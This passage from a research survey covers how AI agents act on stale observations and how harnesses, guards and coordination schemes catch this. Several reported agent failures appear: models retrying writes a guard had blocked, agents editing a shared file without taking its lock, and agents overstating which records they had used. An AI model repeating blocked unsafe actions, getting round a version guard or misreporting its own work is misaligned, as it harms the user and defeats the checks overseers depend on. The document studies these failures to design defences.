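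MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every program that changes the budget goes through it, so an administrator who edits the database directly can still break the limit. The guarantee also doesn't yet cover outside services that can't join a database transaction, such as an airline's booking system. For these, Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money first, sending the order with an identifier that prevents duplicates, and using or releasing the reservation once the outcome is known. This protects the budget but doesn't guarantee the fare, which only the airline can do.

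## What should an agent do when the state has changed?

A failed check prevents a wrong purchase, but the user still wants a ticket. What the agent should do next depends on what changed. Here are some changes that could occur on the ticket page while the agent prepares to buy.

| What has changed | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The price is now $550 | Carry on, because the price is still within the limit |
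| The "Buy" button has moved | Update the click and keep the rest of the plan |
| The price is now $700 | Start the reasoning over and look for another flight |
| The only seats left under $600 are non-refundable | Ask the user |
| Every flight that day has sold out | Give up and report it |

ATR, the system that Lyu, Ren and colleagues built for refunds and similar actions, chooses among such responses using rules that developers write in advance. If several conditions call for different responses, it uses the strictest. If it can't test a condition, it plans again or blocks the action. PUSV and NightWatch have no such rules and start over whenever they cancel an action.

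### Keeping, restarting or updating the action

Even if an agent starts over from the current screen, the screen can change again while the model reasons. Chen and Wang compared three ways for the harness to respond to a change: keeping the original action, running the model again on a newer screenshot, or using a newer screenshot to correct only the click position or the typed code, without another model call. The table shows how many of 100 trials succeeded with Qwen3.8-27B.

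| What changes | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushes a button down once | 0 | not reported | 100 |
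| A named balloon drifts among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

At 2 pixels per second, restarting the model made a click that would always have hit the balloon always miss. The harness restarted the model once the balloon had moved 6 pixels, but this change was benign because the original click would still have hit. The new click missed even though it was based on a newer screenshot. Restarting more than doubled the response time, so the second call apparently took longer than the first, and the balloon moved too far before the click landed. This happened only in a narrow range of speeds, since both clicks hit at 1 pixel per second and both missed at 4.

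Restarting worked well when the screen changed once and then stayed the same, as with the jumping balloon. Updating worked whether the screen changed once or kept changing, because it took a median of 1.2 milliseconds, while another model call added as much as 6.1 seconds.

However, Chen and Wang wrote the updates separately for each task. The code for the balloon task, for example, was written to find a balloon and correct the click position. A general-purpose agent would need to work out which parts of its action were outdated, and calling another model to do this would take time. Updating a coordinate also can't help when the operation itself is wrong, such as when a trading signal reverses and the agent has to sell instead of buy.

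A model can sometimes make a partial update itself. In one example from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a delivery directory changed without notice. GPT-5.5's saved notes were still wrong at the next task, but two tasks later it checked again, corrected the directory in its notes and kept five other details that were still valid. It then used the corrected notes for five more deliveries.

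Correcting a fact after the model has reasoned about it may have little effect. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this on two small models that had to move files but leave locked ones alone. The researchers wrote pairs of task histories that differed in whether a file was locked, then swapped the models' reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning from the unlocked version, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the researchers kept the reasoning and changed the history, the outcome changed in at most two pairs. Correcting only the reasoning's statements about the lock changed the outcome in one pair. For models like these, the harness should supply the new fact before the model reasons or correct the finished action in code.

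### Why starting over can go on forever

An agent that always takes longer to log in than a code lasts never gets in, as on DynWeb's login page. If the code changes every 30 seconds, an agent that needs 20 seconds and starts over as soon as the code changes always succeeds by its second attempt. Chen and Wang's code changed only once, so their 98% success rate doesn't measure how well agents do when they have to restart repeatedly.

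If changes come at random moments, the agent gets in eventually, but it may take a long time. As in the earlier calculation, an attempt with reasoning time g has a chance of exp(−rg) of finishing before a change arrives. The expected number of attempts is therefore

exp(rg)

If the code changes every 10 seconds on average and each attempt takes the agent 20 seconds, the code changes twice per attempt on average, and the agent needs an average of about 7.4 attempts.

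The total time depends on when the harness restarts the model. If it lets each attempt finish before checking, the expected total is g × exp(rg). *Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (2013) derives the same formula for computers that rerun a task after a random fault. If the harness interrupts the model as soon as the code changes, the expected total is (exp(rg) − 1)/r. The table gives both totals for a code that changes every 10 seconds on average.

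| Reasoning time | Expected attempts | Total time, checking at the end | Total time, interrupting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.6 | 8 s | 6 s |
| 10 s | 2.7 | 27 s | 17 s |
| 20 s | 7.4 | 2.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 40 s | 55 | 36 minutes | 9 minutes |

Because the growth is exponential, faster reasoning greatly reduces the expected number of attempts. Chen and Wang's controller cut the median response time of the same 27-billion-parameter model by 85.5% compared with an existing agent, mainly by having the model write less. That cut would reduce a 20-second response to 2.9 seconds and the expected number of attempts from 7.4 to 1.3. Ignoring benign changes also helps, because it lowers r. If only one change in twenty is invalidating, the agent needs about 1.1 attempts instead of 7.4. Ignoring changes doesn't help with a login code, since every new code invalidates the old one.

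The average total time is even worse when some tasks take much longer than others. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) analyses jobs that lose all their progress when a failure occurs. If job lengths follow an exponential distribution and the average job is at least as long as the average time between failures, every job still finishes, but a few long ones take so much time that the expected total time is infinite. The result assumes that a job is the same length on every attempt, whereas a model might find a shorter route the second time.

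A harness therefore needs a limit on restarts, as NightWatch has. Once it reaches the limit, it can reasonably let a click on a dashboard go ahead, but it should stop or ask the user before making a purchase.

### Filling in values at the last moment

With late binding, the model leaves a value open and the harness fills it in from the newest observation just before the action becomes final. Instead of "type 5858", the model writes something like "type the code now on the screen". Chen and Wang's controller combines this with updating. Once the model has proposed an action, the controller works as follows:

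1. It checks whether the operation is still appropriate. If not, it runs the model again.
2. It replaces outdated values and fills in the open ones from the newest screenshot.
3. If the screenshot supports every value, it commits the action. Otherwise, it waits for another observation.

The value can now go stale only during the time needed to read it and deliver the action, not while the model reasons. Late binding should work about as well as the updates in the experiment above, because both take the final value from the same screenshot.

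An agent can safely leave a value open until it acts only if its decision doesn't depend on that value. It should enter the login code whatever the digits are, and press "Buy" wherever the button is. But if it leaves the price open, it will buy the ticket even at $700. An open price needs a condition, such as "at most $600".

### Preparing responses in advance

An agent can also decide beforehand what it will do in each likely case. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, by Dong, Qian and colleagues, describes a system that does this while the screen isn't changing. The model writes a short list of branches, each with a condition to look for, an action and a deadline. When the screen changes, the same model only names the branch that matches, which takes much less time than writing an action. The harness then performs the prepared action if its deadline hasn't passed. If no branch matches,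 the agent plans again.

In the main test, a prompt appeared for 650 milliseconds and asked for one of three keys. An ordinary agent pressed the right key in time in 21 of 42 trials (50%), and the agent with prepared branches did so in 33 (79%). Neither pressed a wrong key. The preparation increased the model's output 3.2 times, and it helped only when the agent had about 2.4 quiet seconds before the prompt.

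The system improved results for only two of six models. The others were too slow, wrote invalid branches or often picked the wrong branch. The branches also have to cover what can happen. In a version of the test with five possible prompts, an agent with too few branches sometimes pressed the wrong key.

On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, the agent with prepared branches completed six and the ordinary agent completed seven. The four tasks that only the prepared agent completed were dashboards with deadlines, where it could list the right responses in advance. The ordinary agent alone completed five tasks, which needed several steps or depended on a value or position that appeared late. Late binding could supply such values, but Dong and colleagues did not test it together with prepared branches.

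Prepared branches work well for the ticket purchase. The agent could decide in advance to buy if the price is $600 or less, look for another flight if it is higher, and report back if the seats are gone.

### What agents do after a blocked write

When a guard on a database or service blocks a write, the agent usually learns about the change from an error message. Zheng and colleagues tested how the message affects what the agent does next. They used 1,839 actions that four small open models had proposed and a guard had blocked because the actions were no longer right. Repeating any of them would have been unsafe. Each model received four different messages about the same blocked actions. The last column of the table shows the rates without Llama-3.2-3B, which behaved very differently from the other models.

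| What the message contained | Tried the unsafe write again | Without Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| The version changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% | 31% |
| The version changed, plus the current record | 26.6% | 5% |
| A condition failed, plus the current record | 5.2% | 2% |
| Which condition failed, plus its current value | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Wording explains only part of the drop from 48.2% to 1.6%. With the first message, the model might still see a record in which its action looked right, so trying again was understandable. For three of the four models, showing the current record accounted for most of the improvement. Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 86.7% of cases even when shown the current record, but in only 13.3% once the message explained that a condition had failed. Naming the particular condition lowered the overall rate by another 3.6 percentage points, less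 than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

Larger models would probably repeat fewer blocked writes, but a better message costs almost nothing. For the ticket, a plain "412 Precondition Failed" tells the model very little. This would be better:

```
Not purchased: the price must be at most $600.
Price when you read it: $500. Price now: $700.
```

The experiment supports a message that names the failed condition and gives the current value. Including the old price, which the experiment didn't test, would show the model which of its beliefs is out of date. A message that gives only the new version number could do harm, because the agent might attach that number to its old decision and get past a version guard. The guard has to stay in place, since some models tried again even after the best message.

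Old values left in the context can mislead even strong models. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes gave an old value after an update, but answered every matching question correctly when they saw only the current state. A harness that restarts the model should therefore replace the old reading where it can, rather than add the new one below it.

Sometimes a write fails because the action has already happened. In one group of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an earlier write had succeeded but the agent couldn't see it yet. The models retried the write in 81.9% of these cases after the least informative message and in 1.9% after the most informative one. If the write is a refund, a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

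A timeout creates the same risk, because the server may have completed the action before the connection failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks for the action's effect before repeating it. If the effect is there, the wrapper reports success. If it is missing, the wrapper resends the request with the same identifier, so that the server can recognize a duplicate. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again. It passes a clear refusal back to the agent without retrying. In simulated customer and invoice tasks, the wrapper reduced duplicate actions and left task success about the same.

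### When earlier steps have already taken effect

In a longer task, a change can also make completed steps wrong. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studied this for changes in the user's request. In its simulated tasks, such as planning an event or arranging travel, each new request contradicted something the agent had already done. The study used DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and compared four ways of responding to the new request.

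| Response | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Completed actions thrown away | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Go back to the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undo everything and start over | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |

Going back to the first conflict gave about the same quality as starting over and discarded far fewer completed actions, such as bookings and messages, but it used 17% more tokens. When the new request only added something, carrying on worked just as well, scoring 3.63 for quality against 3.60.

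These results come from simulated tools and an older model, but some actions are hard or impossible for any agent to undo. An agent can delete a file it created, correct an email, or cancel a booking for a fee, but it may be unable to reverse a settled payment. Zhai and colleagues suggest leaving irreversible steps until late in the task. For example, an agent arranging a trip would check the hotel and the meeting time before buying a non-refundable ticket.

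Desktop agents rarely return to an earlier state unless told to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) led agents into a wrong state and checked whether they restored the earlier one. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, did so less than 1% of the time. Telling the agents to restore the earlier state raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points.

One failure in that study closely resembles acting on a stale observation. An agent was meant to return to an open font menu, but a terminal window covered the screen. The agent scrolled down to find "Times New Roman" as if the menu were still open. It had a current screenshot, so taking another one would not have helped.

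Poor recovery can also make an agent perform worse. When Bang and colleagues added explicit recovery to whole tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, either difference could be due to chance.

### Asking the user or giving up

Asking the user makes sense when the new state raises a question that neither the screen nor the instruction answers. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent may act on a request once it has settled each assumption behind it by observing that the assumption holds, getting the user's decision, or telling the user about it while the action can still be undone. The rule is meant for ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to cancel "my reservation" when there are two, but it also applies when the state has changed. If the only ticket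 left under $600 is non-refundable, the agent can ask before buying it. If the seller allows free cancellation for a day, the agent can buy the ticket and tell the user immediately.

Developers shouldn't rely on the model to know when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the point at which models handed a decision to a person differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and that neither size nor design predicted it. Developers can measure which choice works best for their own agent. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), researchers saved the state of a task and continued it several times from there, with the agent acting, gathering more evidence, asking the user or passing the task to a person, and then compared success, cost and serious errors. If the agent asks the user, it has to check the price again when they reply, as with any approval.

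An agent can give up on part of a task and still finish the rest. In one test case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the right response is to complete the safe parts of an instruction and refuse the part that would delete the user's working directory. In others, the agent should report a failure or a discrepancy instead of inventing a result. An agent that has booked the hotel and then finds every flight sold out should tell the user about the booking, which they may need to cancel.

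## What changes when other agents are writing to the same state?

When several agents share a system, the result can be wrong even if each agent's action was right when it took effect. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services (geo, profile and reservation) with the wrong image, the packaged program that a service runs. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that later receives a small share of the live traffic, with the same image as geo.

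| Time | What happened | geo's image | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the services and finds three with the bad image | Bad | – |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | Bad | – |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with the same image | Bad | Bad |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | Good | Bad |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Running the agents one after the other would have given it the good image in either order: if A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four services to repair, including the canary. In database terms, the run was not serializable, because its final state matches neither order. No alarm was raised because the canary would receive no traffic until the next release.

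A check just before each write would not have stopped B, because geo still had the image B had read when B created the canary. B's reading went stale only two seconds later. A's list was out of date by the time A acted, but the three repairs A made were still right, and only a fourth was missing. This is write skew, as with the two doctors who both went off call.

Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently. This is debatable, because A's closing check listed the new canary and A decided it was outside the incident. A more careful agent might have repaired or reported it.

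### What locks and restarts cost

Locks and optimistic concurrency control both prevent this error. Lyu and colleagues ran the same case with each. The two agents needed 50.2 seconds when they took turns and 31.8 seconds when they ran at the same time without coordination.

With locks, the run took 53.1 seconds. Each agent began by reading widely and held a lock on everything it read. B could not add a canary to the list that A had locked, and A could not change geo, which B had locked. The system broke this deadlock by cancelling B, which then had to wait for A to finish before restarting.

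Optimistic control was slower still, at 63.7 seconds. Both agents ran to the end without waiting, and A finished first. B had read the whole cluster at the start, so A's repairs invalidated B's readings, and B discarded about 32 seconds of work even though only the canary's image was wrong.

Optimistic control is harder to use on live systems because it relies on private copies, and an agent repairing a cluster has to apply a change to find out whether it works. Cancelling an agent to break a deadlock is also harder, because its changes have already taken effect and something has to undo them.

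Agents also manage locks badly. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor in which agents chose tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents forgot to release the lock, and others changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Optimistic concurrency control was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which Lin attributes to the lack of hierarchy among them.

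Coordination can add less overhead than this. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that locking multiplied the cost of a session by at most 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With optimistic control, each restart required about one extra model response, so if one attempt in ten failed, the cost rose by about 11%. A restart in Khan's tests repeated a single response, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' tests it repeated an agent's whole task. Validating after each small step should therefore waste much less work than validating at the end.

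### Notifying agents instead of stopping them

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, lets agents run at the same time and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. It works like this:

1. At launch, the harness puts the agents in a fixed order, such as A first and B second. The final state has to match what they would have produced by running in that order.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes. When an agent reads something, the harness returns a value that includes changes by earlier agents and leaves out changes by later ones.
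3. Writes take effect immediately, but each tool first saves what it needs to reverse the write. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent has changed the same thing, the harness undoes the later change, applies the earlier one and then reapplies the later one. (If the later change simply replaced the old value, the harness can leave it in place.)
4. When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the harness adds a notice to the later agent's context before its next model call.
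5. The notified agent decides whether the change matters. If it does, the agent redoes only the actions that depended on the old value.

In the canary case, A came first in the order. When A repaired geo, the harness notified B, which read geo again and replaced the canary's image with a single command. B kept the rest of its work and finished the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change. The run took 32.8 seconds, only a second longer than the run without coordination, and used 20% more tokens than when the agents took turns.

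Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If every change triggered a notice to the other agent, they would keep halving their numbers. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and is done. The second learns that x is now 4 and sets y to 2, just as if they had taken turns.

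Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone. CoAgent delays these until every earlier agent has finished, so an agent buying a ticket might have to wait for several others. Even when a write can be reversed, doing so restores only the system and doesn't help anyone who used it while it was in the wrong state.

CoAgent also can't give its agents an ordinary shell, because the harness could not identify what each command reads or changes. Instead, a separate agent that can inspect the system but not modify it builds new tools on request. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools, 12 of which made reversible changes.

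### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

For a broader test, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a second task to conflict with each. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows speed and token use relative to having the agents take turns.

| Method | Speed | Tokens | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
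| No coordination | About 1.5× | About 1× | Only 13% of trials ended in a correct state |
| Locks | 1.04× | Well above 1× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | The notified agent misjudged the change in 5% of trials |

Locks and optimistic concurrency control produced correct results far more often than no coordination, but they lost nearly all the speedup from running agents in parallel, while CoAgent kept most of it.

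These results come from pairs of agents whose tasks were designed to conflict. Optimistic control would do better where conflicts are rare. The results also provide little evidence about dozens of agents, which might send each other many more notices.

CoAgent guarantees a serializable result only if a notified agent correctly judges whether a change matters and repairs everything that depended on it. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. A database that detects a conflict refuses the write, but CoAgent lets the model decide what to do, so the error remains if the model misjudges the change.

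Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes. That seems likely, but in one SWE-Touch run Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed messages about a real change as a prompt injection, and such messages help only if the model treats them as genuine.

### Working out what an agent has read

CoAgent relies on tools that declare what they read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that infers what each agent has read from ordinary HTTP traffic. When an agent fetches a shared record, the server logs which version it sent. When the agent writes, the server rejects the write if any other record in that agent's log has changed since the agent fetched it. This extends the If-Match header's version check from the record being written to every record the agent has fetched.

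In Khan's example, two agents have read a record saying that the project uses PostgreSQL. One is writing a database migration and the other is writing tests. A third agent then changes the record to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would save work for the wrong database. S-Bus rejects their writes, so they read the record again and redo the work.

Khan tested the server on agents planning data systems. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated record; with it, none of 638 did. The rate without the check was high because the test had four agents write at the same time to four linked records. Khan did not measure whether relying on outdated records made the plans worse.

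The server can log only what agents request. An agent that fetched a record ten steps ago can keep using the copy in its context without contacting the server again. On a set of coding tasks, 73.9% of the agents' references to records had no matching request in the same step, with a range of 51% to 84% across projects.

Keeping the log for the whole session closes most of this gap. In a later experiment, requests made in the same step covered 44.3% of the records that agents reported using, and requests from earlier steps covered another 55.5%. Khan warns that the agents overstated what they had used, by 32% according to a model and 49% according to a human reviewer, and therefore estimates that the log covers less than 70% of real dependencies. That estimate seems too low, because a record that an agent claimed to use but didn't isn't a dependency the log missed. Records that agents used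 without reporting them are a more serious source of uncertainty.

A longer log also causes more needless rejections, since an agent may no longer need a record it fetched an hour ago. Updating the log without having the model revise its answer fails for the same reason as updating a version number in the background. Khan tried an add-on that fetched a new copy of a record whenever an agent mentioned it but did not make the model rewrite its answer, and the final state was as corrupt as with no check.

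### Stale readings from an agent that writes nothing

An agent can also pass on a stale reading without writing anything a server could check. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan had three agents handle a support ticket. A reporter wrote the ticket, a triager assessed its priority, and an engineer resolved it. Whenever an agent wrote to the shared state, the harness checked whether anything that agent had read had since changed.

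In three of 100 sessions, the triager read the ticket and handed over to the engineer without writing to the shared state, and the reporter changed the ticket in the meantime. The harness had no write to check, so it did not catch the outdated assessment. Without any checks, stale readings occurred in 33 of 100 sessions.

When an agent hands over its work, the system can check whether what the agent read is still current, even if the agent has written nothing. Suppose a triager reads a ticket and hands its work to an engineer. The ticket can still change after the check, so the engineer's write should also depend on the version the triager read. Khan built a system that tracks such dependencies from one agent to the next. In a test with three models, a supervisor retracted 120 plans that another agent had already acted on. The system withdrew the dependent result every time, while a version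 without this tracking left all 120 results in place.

Whether a stale reading does harm depends on what the agent uses it for. Khan reran agents' decisions, changing only the value they had read. In a controlled test, a ticket's priority changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, a reviewer's verdict changed in all 43 cases, an engineer's solution in 18 of 33, and an editor's text in none of 100. The agents in those sessions had read a record before anyone had filled it in, so the session figures compare a missing value with a real one, not an old value with a new one.

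Khan also searched 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems and found no stale readings of this kind, but few of those runs had agents reading state that others would later change. In another of Khan's tests, where three agents shared a workspace, stale readings occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. The risk therefore depends heavily on how a system shares its state.

### Why separate write areas are not enough

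Developers often try to avoid conflicts by giving each agent different things to change. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, are told to work on separate files. This stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but it would not have helped in the canary case. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so they were already writing to separate places, and the error came from what they read.

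The same thing happens in code, as when a colleague changed the upload limit in a separate file. In an example from *Position*, one agent writes a call to a function while another agent renames that function in its own file.

Dividing a project into independent tasks is also difficult. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent divided the work of completing 16 Python projects among up to four other agents. Although 91.4% of the tasks covered a single file, half showed signs of depending on other tasks, and 21.7% of the first tasks overlapped with another agent's files. With up to eight agents, the overlap rose to 35.1%. These measures are rough and partly based on how the manager described the tasks.

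The STORM system divides the work among agents that share one folder, and it rejects an agent's write if any file that agent has read has since changed. The agent then receives the current version of the file it wanted to edit and a list of the other changed files. It also gets a short reservation on the file it wanted to edit, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. The table gives the average share of each project's tests that passed.

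| Model | One agent | Several agents in worktrees | Several agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM outperformed worktrees with all three models, but outperformed a single agent with only one. When Liu and colleagues pooled all the tests, which gives large projects more weight, STORM beat the single agent with every model. The check may not account for all of the improvement, because agents in a shared folder can also see each other's new code while they work. Agents that were only told to stay in their own files scored 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same as with worktrees, and they often broke the rule.

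Agents' changes can conflict even when the agents edit different files. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 167 merge conflicts between agents' pull requests. In 79 of them (47%), the two agents had edited no file in common. The branches had started from different versions of the project, so one branch could contain older changes that clashed with the other agent's edits. The researchers were able to rebuild 48 of these pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly. The sample deliberately overrepresented pairs from different agent products, so 47% isn't a general rate.

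Some systems have agents announce their plans before they write. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim files and broadcast what they intend to do. Its main test found no conflicts in meaning between their changes. The reported rate for CodeCRDT, where agents edit the same text at once, is 5–10%, but the two figures come from different tests. *Claim Plane* (2026) also treats incompatible assumptions as a conflict, even if the planned edits don't overlap. This could catch the renamed function before either agent writes, but only if the first agent knows in advance that it will call the function.

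Cursor eventually stopped trying to prevent every conflict. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes a design in which planner agents hand out tasks and each worker has its own copy of the code. Requiring every commit to be fully correct had slowed the whole system, so Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors and let other agents fix them. The system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin suggests having an agent clean up a separate branch before each release. This approach suits code that nobody is using yet, but an agent that changes a live cluster or spends money may not be able to correct an error before it does harm.

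## Can the model be relied on to check again, and when is it worth the cost?

One view is that the model should decide when to check again, because only the model can identify what its plan depends on. On this view, developers should instruct or train it to check. The other view is that the harness must enforce the check, because the model has no information about what it hasn't seen.

Kadu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 failed clinic bookings when a location changed silently. They also ran the same bookings with more information at the confirmation step.

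| Information at confirmation | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the appointment | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

The reminder barely helped, even though it linked to the answer. But when the model was shown the current location, it nearly always booked correctly. The model could handle the change but rarely checked for it, which suggests that the harness should fetch the current value and leave the model to interpret it.

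Opus 5's success on the insurance claims gives the first view more support, although other models did worse. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in one of ten cases, and in nine when it saw the current policy again. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to five. Opus 5 may have looked up the policy again, but not the appointment, because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions had no such wording.

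### Rewritten prompts, monitors and fused tools

*Mind the Gap*, the 2025 paper on TOCTOU in agents, was an early attempt to compare remedies. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. The paper labels 56 of them as vulnerable because one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. It tests three defences with GPT-4o as the agent.

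| Defence | How it works | Effect on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that rely on old readings | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | A program stops the agent before it completes a pair of tool calls that GPT-4o has labelled as risky | It detected 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own |
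| Fused tools | One call runs both tools, with no reasoning in between | The gap between the two steps fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks |

Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or by about three tasks. The initial 12% is oddly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. At its 14% detection rate, the monitor would flag about eight of those 55 plans, or 12% of all 66, so the figure may count only flagged runs. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

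Fusing tools shortened the gap between reading and acting the most, but it also prevents the model from evaluating the first result before the next step runs. A tool that reads the price and buys the ticket in one call would pay $700 unless its developer had built in the price limit.

This is early work on an older model, and the label "vulnerable" means only that a change could have made the later call wrong. The requests were also already explicit, so rewriting them could improve little. Newer models may follow such instructions better, though the reminder in the clinic task did little to help a much newer model.

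### Confidence as a warning sign

A harness could save effort by checking only the actions the model is unsure about. Zheng and colleagues tested this in the simulator part of their study, where models stated their confidence in each proposed action. They measured how well confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

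Larger models did no better. Gemma4-31B scored 0.49 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.53. Confidence varied little and so provided little information, since 87% of proposals fell in the highest tenth of the scale.

These were all fairly small open models, but a stronger one would face the same obstacle because the simulator hid the current state. A model could be justifiably confident about the record it read and still propose an unsafe write. Without another observation, it could at most take into account that some facts, such as prices, change more often than others.

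### Finding a change and thinking to look for it

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested whether agents that can find a change when asked also look for it when a task depends on it. They collected deaths and departures from office that happened after the models' training data ended. For each event they wrote one request that asked about the change directly, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was still alive, and one that depended on it, such as a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book. They tested each model only on requests for which it had recommended the person in all three attempts without searching, so if it later left the name out, that suggested it had discovered the change.

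With the models' own search tools, accuracy on deaths was typically 40.5 percentage points lower for the indirect request at low reasoning effort and 27.5 points lower at high effort. For departures from office, the gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points. Models apparently check officeholders more often because turnover in office is expected.

The failures came mainly from not searching. In one version of the test, every model had the same search tool, and the prompt included the date and an instruction to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 still did not search on 68% of the indirect requests about people who had died. It avoided the dead person in only 26.5% of its answers, but was right 96.5% of the time when asked directly. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time.

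More reasoning improved accuracy, mostly because the models searched more. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the indirect requests about deaths rose from 35.5% at low reasoning effort to 94.5% at high. This is good evidence that a model can check, or learn to check, an assumption nobody mentioned.

In this test, the outdated fact comes from training, the agent has never looked it up, and a single search would correct it. A model can also work out that its training data is months old. An agent whose environment changes mid-task, such as one that read a price ten seconds ago, has already looked and has less reason to doubt what it found. Extra reasoning also helps less in that case, because it lengthens the check-use gap. In both situations, the agent has to recognize an unstated assumption before it can check it.

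### When the new value is there and the old one wins

Checking again helps only if the agent uses what it finds. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "state drift" for cases where a model has the new information in its context but acts on an outdated or incomplete version. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. It got 36 wrong, and two other models both classified 16 of those errors (about 5% of all the questions) as state drift. Human reviewers tended to classify fewer such errors as drift, so 16 is probably an upper estimate.

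Fan and colleagues then built a harder test, StateMemBench, from conversations in which careless reading gives a wrong answer. In one pattern, a speaker states a result calculated from a number and later changes the number. A model that repeats the original result is wrong even if it can recall the new number. With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly.

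StateMem, a method that tracks which facts have been replaced, raised the score to 36.3%. It stores each fact separately, marks it when a later statement replaces it, and withholds the old version when the model answers. It also flags any fact that depended on the old one. The same researchers designed the traps and the method, which probably makes the result look better than it is. On LongMemEval, an existing benchmark, the model scored 65.6% with StateMem, about the same as the 66.6% it scored with the full history.

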